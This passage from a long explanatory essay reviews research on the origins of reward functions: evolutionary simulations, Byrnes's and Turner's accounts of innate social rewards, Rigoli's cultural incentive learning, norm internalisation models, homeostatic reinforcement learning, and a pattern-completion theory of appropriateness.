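The creature that cared only about eating did far worse than one that cared about nothing. It expected food where it had found food before and got stuck. The creature with the best mixture made the same mistake, but its strong taste for novelty drove it to search the other corridors.

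Singh and colleagues conclude that rewards of this kind make up for a learner's limitations. A simple reward for fitness would be enough for a creature that lived long enough in an unchanging world and had a learning method that could eventually find the best behaviour. Their creatures died too soon for that in the box experiment and saw too little in the maze. Samuelson and Swinkels reached much the same conclusion about creatures that make errors of judgement. The two groups used very different models, which makes the conclusion more convincing.

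Animals seem to have innate rewards of this sort. Singh and colleagues review older experiments in which hungry rats sometimes preferred exploring a new space to eating, and crossed electrified grids to do it. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. Exploring keeps its appeal even after it stops leading to food or safety, which we wouldn't expect if it were only an acquired reward.

The simulations provide less evidence about how human rewards arose. The researchers chose the ingredients, such as thirst, the state of the boxes and novelty, and in the first two experiments they tried every combination on a list. They also measured fitness by counting meals. Their results show that a better reward than fitness can exist, but not that mutation and selection would find it.

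### Rewards that evolve without a fitness score

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, removed the central score. Their simulated creatures move around a flat world, gaining energy by eating and using it to move and stay alive. A creature with more energy is more likely to reproduce and less likely to die, and no program ranks the creatures or chooses which ones reproduce. Each creature inherits two numbers from its single parent, a reward for eating and a reward for effort, with small random changes. Its neural network is random at birth, so it has to learn how to move and eat by reinforcement learning.

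The rewards began close to zero. After 300 to 400 generations, the reward for eating was positive for nearly all the creatures in all five runs, and mostly above 4 on a scale from −10 to 10. So birth, death and inheritance were enough to produce a liking for food. The reward for effort varied more, ending slightly negative in three runs, which looks like fatigue and saves energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya guess that a love of movement helps newborns explore before they have found food, although it wastes energy later in life.

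The rewards that evolved depended on how hard life was. In a smaller world, food was so easy to find that the reward for eating hardly evolved. When the food kept moving from one corner of the world to another, the reward for effort became mostly negative in all five runs.

They also added a poor food with a fifth of the usual energy and, in a separate experiment, a poisonous food that took energy away. Creatures could tell these apart from normal food. The reward for poor food drifted in different directions in different runs, and the reward for poison ended up positive in most runs. The creatures survived anyway, because they liked normal food more. Selection fixed the reward that mattered most and let the others vary. If human rewards evolved in a similar way, some may have no evolutionary purpose, so it would be a mistake to look for a benefit behind every innate taste.

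Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated creatures whose rewards change through experience instead of random mutation. The penalty for pain is fixed, but for each kind of reward, a creature inherits from its mother a weight and an expectation of how much it should have collected by a given age. When it becomes a mother, it passes on a slightly larger weight if it has collected more than expected, and a slightly smaller one if it has collected less.

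Bailey's test added a steadily growing supply of worthless coins. At the start, picking up a coin earned 0.3, the same as the weight on eating. In 80 runs with fixed rewards, every population died out because its members spent too much time on coins and too little on eating and mating. Continued learning delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. In principle, the creatures could have earned more reward by ignoring some coins and living longer, but they never discovered this in time.

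When mothers could adjust the rewards, 10 of 12 populations survived the faster flood and 8 of 10 survived the slower one. The reward for a coin fell to about 0.04 or less. Mothers who happened to collect many coins passed on a stronger taste for them but had fewer offspring, so the taste faded from the population. When coins instead added energy and made reproduction more likely, their reward rose to the maximum of 1.

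The method failed when the coins were strongly poisonous, with all 12 populations dying out. All 12 also died out in the faster flood when body traits, such as size and lifespan, could evolve alongside rewards. The method also has problems as a model of human evolution. The process looks more like upbringing than genetic inheritance, because human mothers do not rewrite their genes when they get more of something than they expected. The creatures also share a single learned set of behaviours, whereas each newborn in Kanagawa and Doya's work starts from scratch.

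### How a genome can reward what it cannot describe

These simulated creatures are rewarded for simple things, such as a full stomach or an open box. People also seem to care about things that no sense organ detects directly. A baker may be glad that a friend in another town enjoyed a cake. If some innate reward lies behind this gladness, the genome must somehow specify "my friend is happy", although genes contain no description of the friend or of what a happy thought looks like in a particular brain.

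Steve Byrnes has tried to solve this problem in his writing on brain-like AI. He divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up about 96% of the brain by volume. Byrnes thinks it learns from scratch. The genome supplies its layout and learning rules, but its outputs are useless until experience has shaped them. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits are largely innate. It monitors the body, does its own crude processing of sensory input, triggers reactions such as flinching, and sends the signals that train the learning subsystem. Dopamine may carry some of those signals.

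Parts of this picture are well established. Neuroscientists can make a well-fed mouse eat by activating one small group of cells in its hypothalamus. Human infants less than an hour old turn further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one, so some detection of faces is innate. The cortex is also flexible. When researchers at MIT rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the brain's hearing pathway, the auditory cortex took on some visual processing.

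The claim that the whole learning subsystem starts from scratch is a disputed hypothesis. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, for example, argues that infants begin life with some understanding of objects and numbers. If she is right, the genome may build more into the cortex than Byrnes allows.

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, explains why the genome would have such trouble. A person learns concepts such as "friend", "death" or "being cheated" through experience, and each brain stores them in its own pattern of connections. The genome is fixed at conception, before these patterns exist, so it can't contain an instruction to connect fear to whichever neurons will one day represent death. It can attach fear to something simple, such as a sudden loud noise, and it can set up the rules by which the brain learns. Turner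 concludes that most human values and many human biases must come from learning. Turner makes a separate claim that trained agents don't generally seek reward itself.

The argument is persuasive about individual concepts, but it may overstate how unpredictable brains are. Literate adults have a patch of cortex that responds to written words, in roughly the same place whether they read English or Chinese. Writing is far too recent for natural selection to have reserved a place for it, so similar wiring and similar experience evidently lead different brains to put some learned abilities in similar places. Genes could in principle exploit such regularities, but a genetic mechanism that could target the right region would still be far from able to pick out the thought "my friend is happy" within it.

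Byrnes proposes that the brain learns the connection that the genome can't specify. Suppose the brainstem has a crude innate detector for faces and voices. The detector's responses train a predictor in the learning subsystem. The predictor receives signals passing through the cortex and learns which of them tend to occur when the detector is active.

When the neighbour is in the room, the baker's cortex contains some pattern that stands for the neighbour, and the detector responds to the neighbour's face. The predictor learns to associate the two. When the baker later thinks of the neighbour while alone, the same pattern occurs and activates the predictor, though no face is in sight. The predictor's output goes to the steering subsystem, which now has a signal that means, in effect, "thinking about a person". The genome only had to specify the face detector, the predictor and the wiring between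 them, not where the baker's brain would store the idea of a neighbour.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

A pleasure predictor could also learn which patterns in the cortex accompany the baker's own enjoyment, trained by the steering subsystem's innate reactions to sweetness, warmth and so on. Byrnes assumes that people understand someone else's enjoyment partly with the concepts they use for their own. So when the baker pictures the neighbour eating cake, the pleasure predictor becomes slightly active, even though the baker is tasting nothing.

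The steering subsystem then receives two signals at once, one that the baker is thinking about a person and another that the thought involves pleasure. An innate circuit could respond to this combination with a reward, or with a penalty if the predicted feeling is distress. Byrnes calls this Sympathy Reward. If the brain treats the other person as an enemy rather than a friend, the signs are reversed, and the enemy's misfortune feels good.

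Approval Reward comes from the same mechanism when the other person's feelings are about oneself. If the neighbour looks at the baker with delight, the baker is thinking about someone who feels pleasure, and that person is paying attention to the baker. Being looked at is itself arousing, and Byrnes suggests that this arousal makes the reward much stronger. Contempt from someone the baker likes would be correspondingly painful.

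Both rewards respond to thoughts, so the other person doesn't have to be present. The baker may get Sympathy Reward from imagining the neighbour's breakfast, and may feel proud of a perfect loaf that nobody else will see, because an old teacher would have admired it. Someone can also avoid the penalty for a stranger's suffering without helping, by not thinking about it or by not thinking of the stranger as a person. Byrnes uses this to explain how the same people can be compassionate in one setting and callous in another.

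This part of the account is conjecture. Byrnes worked out what such a circuit would have to do and where it might be, but did not start from recordings of one. Some of its components are real. For example, brains learn to predict innate reactions, as when a dog salivates at the sound that comes before food. But the specific combination of signals, the switch between friend and enemy, and the shared origin of sympathy and approval still need direct evidence.

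A simpler explanation is that other people's happiness is an acquired reward. A child learns that good things happen when its parents are cheerful, and comes to value cheerfulness in others. The evidence on curiosity suggests a way to test the two explanations. An acquired reward should fade when it stops leading to other rewards, yet many people keep caring about strangers in the news who will never do anything for them. This favours an innate reward, but not decisively, because friends may praise such concern and so maintain an acquired reward.

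Praise also matters in Byrnes's account. Approval Reward makes it feel good to be admired but doesn't specify what people will admire, so two children with the same innate reward could learn to be proud of very different things if one grows up among bakers and the other among soldiers.

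## The view that culture also decides what people find rewarding

Defenders of this view agree that natural selection gave humans innate rewards, but they think the society a person grows up in can add others. A child raised among bakers and a child raised among soldiers would then differ in what they want for its own sake, not only in what earns them praise.

Culture could affect a future baker in three ways. It could supply information, such as a recipe for a cake the child already wants. It could reward and punish the child through other people, who praise a good loaf and laugh at a flat one. Or it could lead the child to want good bread for its own sake, so that the adult takes care over a loaf nobody else will see. Recipes and praise may change only how the child pursues ends that evolution set, so culture helps shape the reward function only if it creates new ends.

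In *On the origin of the reward function* (2025), the psychologist Francesco Rigoli reviews the evidence that culture also decides what people find rewarding. He treats a decision as a search through a tree of possible actions and their results. The search uses beliefs about what leads to what, for example that opening the fridge leads to chocolate with probability 0.9, and a reward function that assigns a number to each outcome. The function might give the chocolate 10 and the fridge 0, because the fridge is useful only as a means. Rigoli asks how an outcome that starts at zero comes to be rewarding in itself.

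In this view, a planner uses the reward function to make choices, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward function trains the agent. Once a person treats an outcome as an end, Rigoli counts it as part of the reward function, while Byrnes would count it among the person's learned values. The two views therefore differ partly in terminology, but they also disagree about whether a new end can last after the innate reward it came from is gone, and whether people can acquire one without any such reward.

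### Working for a light after the food turns bad

In a typical experiment on conditioned reinforcement, researchers repeatedly show a rat a light and then give it food. Later they give the rat a lever that turns on the light but brings no food, and the rat presses it again and again. The rat may now want the light for its own sake, or it may be pressing the lever because it expects food.

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, tested whether rats want a cue for itself or only as a route to the reward it signals. After the rats had learned that a cue signalled sugar water, the researchers put them off the sugar water by giving it to them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Rats that wanted the cue only as a route to sugar water should then have ignored a lever that produced the cue, but the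 rats still pressed it.

A standard rule for this kind of learning suggests why:

V(t + 1) = V(t) + α(R(t) − V(t))

V is the value of the cue, R is the value of the food that follows it, and α sets the speed of learning. If the food is worth 10 and α is 0.5, the cue's value rises from 0 to 5, then to 7.5 and 8.75. The illness came when the cue was absent, so the rule did not lower V. Rigoli calls the result a cached value, a stored number that no longer depends on why it was stored.

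Burke, Franz and colleagues, in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, got the same result with flavoured pellets. Making the pellets aversive had no detectable effect on how hard the rats worked for the cue, although with only eleven rats the study could have missed a moderate effect. They also created a cue that signalled which flavour was coming but added little to the rats' general expectation of something good. Rats worked for this cue too, but in a companion study they stopped once the food had lost its value. Rats can therefore work for a cue either for its own sake or because it signals a particular food.

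Rats also differ in whether they approach a cue that predicts food or go to where the food will arrive. Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, note that in recent studies, rats that went to the food location were sensitive to a fall in the food's value and rats that approached the cue were not.

Acquired rewards may also create further ones. The psychologist Robert Rescorla taught animals that a light meant food, and then that a tone meant the light, without giving any food this time. When he devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. Rigoli infers that an acquired reward becomes more independent of the innate one as the chain between them grows longer. If this is true of people, it matters for culture, where approval may make school grades rewarding,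 grades may make a university place rewarding, and the place may do the same for a career. But Rescorla measured automatic responses to the tone, and nobody has tested whether animals would work to hear such a tone after the food had lost its value.

None of this strictly requires a new reward function. The Q-learning agent in the kitchen also stores values, which can be out of date. But a stored estimate should fade if the cue keeps appearing without food. In the example above, it would fall from 8.75 to about 4.4 and then 2.2. Acquired rewards do fade like this in the laboratory, so they look more like outdated estimates than things valued for their own sake.

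Acquired rewards may not fade completely, though. After a conditioned response such as salivation has died out in one cage, it often returns in another, and Rigoli suspects the same is true of acquired rewards. *The amygdala*, a review of research on that brain region, describes conditioned reinforcement as strongly resistant to fading. If acquired rewards might also last a very long time, this weakens the argument that concern for strangers must be innate because it persists even when they give nothing in return.

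Rigoli argues that selection built a brain that confuses means with ends because this saves calculation. Working out every consequence of a chess move is impossible, and hunting was probably no simpler. A person who wants money for its own sake doesn't have to work out in every market what it will eventually buy. Similarly, in simulations by Singh and colleagues, creatures with limited abilities did better when they were rewarded for things other than fitness.

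### Taking over other people's ends

Other people can create acquired rewards in the same way the researchers did with the light. If parents give a child cake after every successful exam, success may become something the child wants for its own sake. Children can also learn from rewards that go to someone else. In one experiment that Rigoli describes, children who had watched others see a light and then get a reward were later keener to turn on the light than children who had not. Researchers have not repeated the experiment after devaluing the reward, so the children may have valued the light only as a sign of the reward.

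Rigoli also proposes a process called imitative incentive learning, which needs no innate reward. A person works out someone else's goal and adopts it. The idea came partly from Albert Bandura's experiments of the early 1960s, in which children who watched an adult attack a doll later attacked it more than children who had not seen the adult, even when nobody had rewarded the adult.

Psychologists usually explain such imitation either as automatic copying of movements or as a way to bond with the person being watched. Rigoli argues that neither explanation fits every case. Children often copy what a person is trying to achieve rather than the exact movements, and the children Bandura studied imitated the adult when there was no obvious social benefit.

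A clean test of this view is hard to find. In one study, reading about someone pursuing money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it. In another, people chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. After choosing for a partner, they shifted towards the partner's preferences when choosing for themselves. But the partner had been giving them feedback, which may have worked as reward or punishment. In a third, people favoured a symbol after seeing someone else choose it. The symbols led to money, however, so participants may simply have concluded that the other person knew which one paid better.

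Rigoli's best evidence comes from an experiment with children aged three to five. At first, getting a plastic disc for a correct answer did not improve their performance. It did after they saw other children receive discs, though they could not see what those children had done to earn them. The discs had never led to food, money or anything else the children wanted, so Rigoli concludes that the discs had become an end in themselves.

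A smaller follow-up, *Peer presence and the emergence of conditioned reinforcement from observation*, used strings and toothpicks with three preschoolers. The researchers put these in a cup beside each child but did not let the child have them. Being refused the items made them attractive only if another child was there.

Rigoli's conclusion is a little too strong. The experiment rules out the discs being a means to some familiar prize, but having what other children have may itself feel good. The child would then still want the disc as a means to belonging, or to not being left out.

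The evidence for each step comes from different species and varies in strength:

| Step | Evidence from | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A cue for food becomes worth working for | Rats | Whether it is an end or a means |
| The cue keeps its appeal after the food loses its value | Rats | Whether the amount of training matters |
| A cue for that cue becomes attractive too | Laboratory animals | Whether they would work for it after devaluation |
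| A cue for something bad becomes worth avoiding | Rats, and people in a gambling task | Whether people avoid the cue for its own sake |
| Watching others get rewards makes a cue attractive | Children | No devaluation test |
| Watching others get an object makes it attractive | Young children | Few studies, and a possible wish to belong |
| An ideal such as generosity becomes an end | No direct test | The whole mechanism |

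The last row matters most for this view, because cultures differ much more in their ideals than in their attitudes to lights. Rigoli suggests that people generalise, though he acknowledges that this is speculation. Someone who has won approval for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to parents might conclude that respecting tradition is what matters, and pursue it even where nobody has ever rewarded it. Instructions can also set goals in the laboratory, but Rigoli doubts that they work through a separate mechanism.

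### How norms could become ends

The theory of cultural group selection explains why humans might have evolved to adopt goals from other people. The anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argue that customs evolve, as genes do. People copy their neighbours, which makes customs more alike within a group and different between groups. Migration tends to even out genetic differences between groups, but newcomers can adopt local customs, so cultural differences last longer. If a group whose customs encourage cooperation tends to outlast or outgrow its rivals, those customs spread.

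It would favour people who internalise norms, meaning that they follow a norm as an end in itself and not just to avoid trouble. Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, built a simulation to see whether this ability could evolve. Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, later reran it with a wider range of norms. Each individual decides whether to join in a group task (x is 1 or 0) and whether to punish those who don't (y is 1 or 0). It chooses the combination that maximises

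u = (1 − α)π(x, y) + α(vₓx + vᵧy)

Here π is the material payoff, which includes a share of what the group produces, minus the costs of cooperating and punishing and any harm from being punished by others. vₓ and vᵧ are the values that the society's norm places on cooperating and punishing. α is an inherited number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the individual has internalised the norm. The first part of the formula includes punishment by others, which anyone would want to avoid. The second part adds a new goal, which is to follow the norm for its own sake.

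Suppose an individual loses a net 0.2 by cooperating, and cooperation has a value of 0.5 under the norm. Someone with an α of 0.1 won't cooperate, because 0.1 × 0.5 is less than 0.9 × 0.2. But if the threat of punishment reduces the net loss to 0.05, the same person will cooperate.

In Kido and Takezawa's version, groups had 16 members, and half of them moved to other groups in every generation. Almost nobody cared about norms at the start. Selection among individuals always worked against caring, since those who ignored the norm kept more for themselves, but selection among groups could favour it because more cooperative groups were more likely to survive and multiply. The outcome after 30,000 generations depended on the norm. Where it strongly favoured punishing free riders, α typically settled between 0.2 and 0.4 and over 80% of individuals cooperated.

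Norms that placed a high value on cooperation itself produced little cooperation. With vₓ at 1 and vᵧ at 0.5, only about 3% cooperated. One likely reason is that such a norm leads anyone who cares about it even slightly to cooperate at once, while free riders in the same group benefit from that cooperation and leave more offspring. Punishment reduces the free riders' advantage.

The original simulations also produced a few "oversocialized" individuals who would make extreme sacrifices for their group, and others who were immune to norms. In another simulation, *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021), internalisers always remained a small minority, unlike in the original ones. They did not necessarily cooperate more than others, but under some conditions they still raised cooperation considerably by setting off bursts of it in other people and making the bursts last longer.

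Group selection may not be the only reason people come to care about norms. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests that people who depend on sharing food have good reason to choose partners who find sharing rewarding in itself. Caring about the norm could then benefit the individual, if others can recognise it. Since people can claim to care when they don't, those who do care would have to prove it by making some sacrifice.

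These models show that selection could favour a brain that takes some of its goals from society. They don't explain which goals a society will supply, because the researchers choose the values of vₓ and vᵧ and keep them fixed.

In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) try to fill that gap with the example of serfs in medieval France. A lord who ran the local court could punish a serf for disobedience, so obedience came to seem good in itself. Serfs also heard about other people's rewards and punishments through rumours and folk tales. They probably copied other serfs more than nobles, whom they saw as a different kind of person. If the social order changed, direct rewards would push people towards new values, but imitation would keep them close to the old ones. The example is only an illustration, and its list of what serfs wanted is hypothetical.

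Goals can spread by imitation even if they don't increase fitness. A preference for small families can spread this way, which may be one reason birth rates are falling.

### Sharing money in different societies

Experiments with real money show how much people's treatment of others varies between societies. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich et al., 2001) reported results from 15 small-scale societies. The average offer ranged from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. University students in rich countries typically offer a little over 40%.

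Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperating outside the family. In Lamalera, for example, people need a large crew to hunt whales and have detailed rules for dividing the catch. Differences between individuals, such as age, sex and wealth, explained little of the variation in offers.

But a proposer may make a generous offer only because they expect people to reject a low one. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players rejected offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it. Those players may have wanted ordinary things and known the local customs well.

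*Ontogeny of Prosocial Behavior Across Diverse Societies* (House et al., 2013) reports a study of 326 children aged 3 to 14 in six societies. In one game, a child could take two rewards and leave another child with none, or take one and give one. The other child couldn't refuse, so the first child had no rejection to fear. In all six societies, sharing became less common as children approached middle childhood. The societies then diverged as older children's behaviour moved towards that of local adults. When children could give without losing a reward, giving increased steadily with age and varied little between societies.

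A later study of eight societies, by House and colleagues (2020), linked this pattern more directly to norms. Adults' willingness to share matched what other members of their society judged to be right. The researchers also told some children that sharing was right and others that keeping the rewards was right. In all eight societies, children became more responsive to these messages in middle childhood, at about the age when sharing began to differ between societies. The readiness to learn norms therefore appears to develop similarly across societies, even though the norms differ.

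Even these results don't prove that children acquire new ends, because a child may share to please the adult running the game. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, describe an early economic model by George Akerlof that makes the difficulty clear. In slightly simplified form, the utility of an action is

u(x) = π(x) − A₁(1 − x)y − A₂(1 − x)ȳ

Here x is 1 if the person follows the norm and 0 if not, y is 1 if the person believes in the norm and 0 if not, and ȳ is the proportion of other people who support it. A₁ is the discomfort of acting against their own belief, and A₂ is the strength of the damage to their reputation.

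Suppose that breaking a norm brings a material gain of 2, a believer's discomfort at breaking it (A₁) is 3, and the loss of reputation if everyone else supports it (A₂) is 4. A believer will obey even if no one else supports the norm, because the discomfort exceeds the gain. A non-believer will also obey if 80% of others support it, because the loss of reputation is then 3.2. An observer would see the same behaviour in both unless support collapsed, for example to 20%, in which case only the believer would still obey.

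### Learning to like chilli

Chilli is a good test case because the innate reaction to it is negative. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, activates the same nerve endings as painful heat. Young children dislike chilli, and so do most adults when they first try it. Yet huge numbers of people eat it every day and find food dull without it.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Rozin studied how people in a Mexican village came to like chilli. Parents introduced it gradually, and children generally came to like it within a few years, without anyone paying or forcing them to eat it. The village's dogs and pigs regularly ate leftovers containing chilli but still preferred food without it. Rozin and colleagues also largely failed to make laboratory rats like chilli, even after long exposure. Exposure alone is therefore unlikely to fully explain why people come to like it.

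All three cultural influences may affect how people come to eat chilli. Older relatives show a child that the burning is harmless and which dishes chilli suits. They may also admire a child who can take the heat. But many adults eat chilli when they are alone and say they enjoy the burn itself, which suggests that they aren't just putting up with it to be admired.

Rozin compared this enjoyment to that of a roller coaster, where the body reacts as if to danger while the person knows there is none. This suggests that culture's influence has a limit, since the nerve endings still respond and a large enough dose will hurt anyone. Rigoli likewise argues that experience can dramatically change the value of innate rewards and punishments in general but is unlikely to erase it. The enjoyment may also come partly from other innate rewards, such as excitement or the nourishment in the meal. Culture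 seems to have turned a sensation that people are born disliking into one they seek out.

### Is it all approval in the end?

A defender of the previous view can reply that culture only redirects innate social rewards, such as Byrnes's Approval Reward. People in different societies would then pursue different things for the same underlying reason. The discs and the money games are compatible with this reply.

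The usual test of whether people have internalised a norm is whether they follow it when no one is there to reward or punish them. *How we learn social norms* adds that people who have internalised a norm follow it even when those around them do not, but it only proposes ways the brain might store such a norm. The test doesn't settle whether culture has changed what people find rewarding, because on Byrnes's account an imagined audience can reward them too.

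A better test would make approval lose its value, as Parkinson and colleagues did with sugar water. Someone who leaves a strict religious community may come to despise its leaders and stop wanting their approval, yet still feel disgust at a food the leaders forbade. If the disgust remains after their approval has lost its value, then avoiding the food has become an end in itself. Stories like this are common, but they aren't controlled experiments, and the person may still care what they imagine a grandparent would think.

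How much this objection matters depends on the purpose. If it is right, the basic list of human rewards comes from evolution alone and, strictly speaking, culture does not help determine it. But the list would be of little use for predicting behaviour. Someone who knows that the Machiguenga and the people of Lamalera all want approval still can't tell which of them will offer a stranger more than half.

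### Praise as a message

Experiments on how people teach suggest that the objection is often wrong to treat approval as a reward that shapes behaviour much as food shapes a rat's. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho and colleagues (2019) had people train simulated learners with positive and negative feedback. In one task, the learner was a cartoon dog that had to follow a path to a door without walking on the flowers.

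People tended to praise the dog for each step in the right direction. If a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, the dog gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever. Reaching the door ends the points, so a dog that simply maximises praise should never get there. Trainers could prevent this by deducting at least as many points for a step back as they give for a step forward, but people often didn't, even when they could see the dog exploiting their feedback.

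The feedback makes sense if people mean it as a message. "Good" then means that the learner is going the right way, and a learner who understands this will carry on to the door. Children evidently interpret praise in a similar way. A child who treated praise as plain reward might tip the toys back onto the floor after tidying them, to earn praise for tidying them again, but most children soon understand that their parents want a tidy room.

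Praise and blame feel good or bad, but they can also teach a child what other people value. This fits Rigoli's proposal that people work out one another's goals and sometimes adopt them. A child can still know that a parent wants a tidy room without wanting one, and an innate desire for approval may be what leads the child to want it too.

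## The view that people are not reward-driven agents

A child who tidies a room may want approval, or may have worked out how people in that house behave. Some researchers think the second explanation covers most human conduct. Others reject the reward-driven view for different reasons. Some critics accept that rewards shaped people's habits and tastes, and deny only that people now act to maximise reward. Others also try to explain those habits and tastes without reward.

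### Regulating instead of maximising

People usually stop eating once they have had enough, which would be odd if they wanted as much reward as possible. Sterling (2018) argues in *Predictive regulation and human design* that natural selection favoured animals that match their intake to their needs. Wild animals tend not to overeat, partly because looking for food exposes them to predators. Today's hunter-gatherers generally meet their needs in a few hours' work a day or less, leaving plenty of time for music and ceremonies.

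The textbook account of such regulation is homeostasis, in which the body corrects errors, such as low blood sugar, after they occur. Sterling thinks the brain mostly predicts needs and prepares for them, which he calls allostasis. Before a game of tennis, for example, it sets glucose to the level the muscles will need. Prediction makes errors smaller and rarer, so the body wastes less energy.

Sterling still has to explain why people in rich countries keep wanting more. He accepts that the brain learns from pulses of dopamine, which come when something turns out better than expected and feel like brief satisfaction. He argues that a forager's day contains many such small surprises but an office or a supermarket contains few, so people look for surprise in larger quantities, such as a bigger burger. His evidence for this history is thin. He notes that obesity is highest in the most unequal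 countries, but that pattern has many possible explanations.

Sterling therefore does not deny that rewards shape people. He denies that people are built to pile up reward without limit.

A defender of reward can reply that regulating and maximising may be the same thing. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define "drive" as the distance between the body's present state and its ideal state, or set point. Reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces that distance:

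D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the body's present state, made up of the levels hᵢ of things such as water and energy. Each hᵢ* is the set point for hᵢ, and K is what a meal or a drink adds. The numbers n and m control the shape of the drive function. If both are 2, drive is the straight-line distance between the body's present state and its set points.

Suppose the set points for energy and water are 10 units each. Someone with 4 units of energy and 2 of water is 6 short of one and 8 short of the other, so the drive is √(36 + 64) = 10. A dry sandwich adds 6 units of energy. Its reward depends on who eats it:

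| State before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short of 6 energy and 8 water | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Short of 6 energy only | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Short of nothing | 0 | 6 | −6 |

The sandwich is less rewarding to someone who is thirsty, and it is punishing to someone who is already full. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore stop eating when it is full. If n is larger than m and both are above 1, the same mouthful is also more rewarding to a hungrier animal, as experiments with rats suggest.

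Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward over time is equivalent to staying as close as possible to the set point. Suppose the hungry and thirsty person also has a drink worth 8 units of water, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Drinking first brings a reward of 4 and then 6, for a return of 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4. Eating first brings 2 and then 8, for a return of 9.2. Drinking first also leaves the person closer to the set point between the two steps, with a drive of 6 instead of 8. In general, for any route to the set point,

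return = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (discounted sum of later drives)

D₀ is the drive at the start, which no later choice can change, so any choice that increases the return reduces the deviations. Without discounting, both orders would bring a return of exactly 10, and the person would have no reason to hurry. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards.

The homeostatic model can also learn to predict needs. In an older experiment, researchers repeatedly gave animals a cue followed by ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the fall in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned to do the same. Reward learning may therefore produce allostasis, at least in part.

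The theory explains pleasure less well. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths but showed no interest in a key that put it directly into their stomachs, although both supplied the water they needed. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain estimates a drink's benefit from its taste. This helps explain the appeal of sweeteners such as saccharin.

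To explain overeating, they add a bonus, T, to the reward for each mouthful of very tasty food. If drive is the squared distance from the set point, as in the simplest version, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the energy each mouthful supplies. With K = 2 and T = 8, the agent eats as though its set point were 2 units higher. But the bonus meets no bodily need, so regulation no longer explains every reward.

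Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory does not account for social rewards or novelty. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes proposals to fill the gap. People might set financial goals that work like set points, and recent studies of the hypothalamus suggest that the brain regulates social contact much as it regulates food intake. A set point for social contact is plausible, since people can have too much of it as well as too little. A set point for curiosity is harder to identify. If theorists can place a set point wherever behaviour happens to stop, the theory no longer makes testable predictions.

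### Doing what someone like me would do

Many of the things people care about most meet no bodily need. In seventeenth-century Russia, religious dissenters accepted persecution to keep making the sign of the cross with two fingers rather than three. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) cites this conflict as an example of how seriously people take what is fitting, even when it makes no material difference.

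Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, borrow a description of decision-making from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, in which a person acts as if answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do here? People need not ask themselves these questions in words. Leibo and colleagues propose that the brain answers them by completing patterns, much as a large language model continues a text.

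Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana on the table. Her brain combines these facts with any relevant memories, and a network trained on past experience produces the most likely continuation, which is that Alice eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, the most likely continuation is that she eats the banana. She also eats the banana if she remembers that apples are forbidden, but that memory will also affect her behavior in many other situations.

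If Alice recalls the same rule often enough, it becomes part of the network and she no longer has to remember it. Someone who has grown up eating only vegetables may never think of buying meat, even when it is on sale. No part of this process assigns a number to the apple or the banana. Alice may have goals, such as making money, but they come from the role she is in at the time.

Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour. They argue that pattern completion can explain everything that reward can, because a powerful enough network could predict what a reward maximiser would do. They also consider pattern completion simpler, since nobody has to specify a reward function, and think it explains tastes better. People often come to like the music they heard at home and school, so the behaviour comes before the preference. A defender of reward can add a slow evolutionary process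 that supplies the preferences for fast learning, as in the second of the four views. Leibo and colleagues suspect that such additions are like the epicycles in Ptolemy's astronomy, which made the theory fit observations by complicating it.

Their point about tastes is good, but the claim to simplicity is doubtful because they replace the reward function with a network that already contains a whole culture's common sense. A network that can continue any pattern can also fit any behaviour, so it explains little until someone specifies which patterns a given person will have learned.

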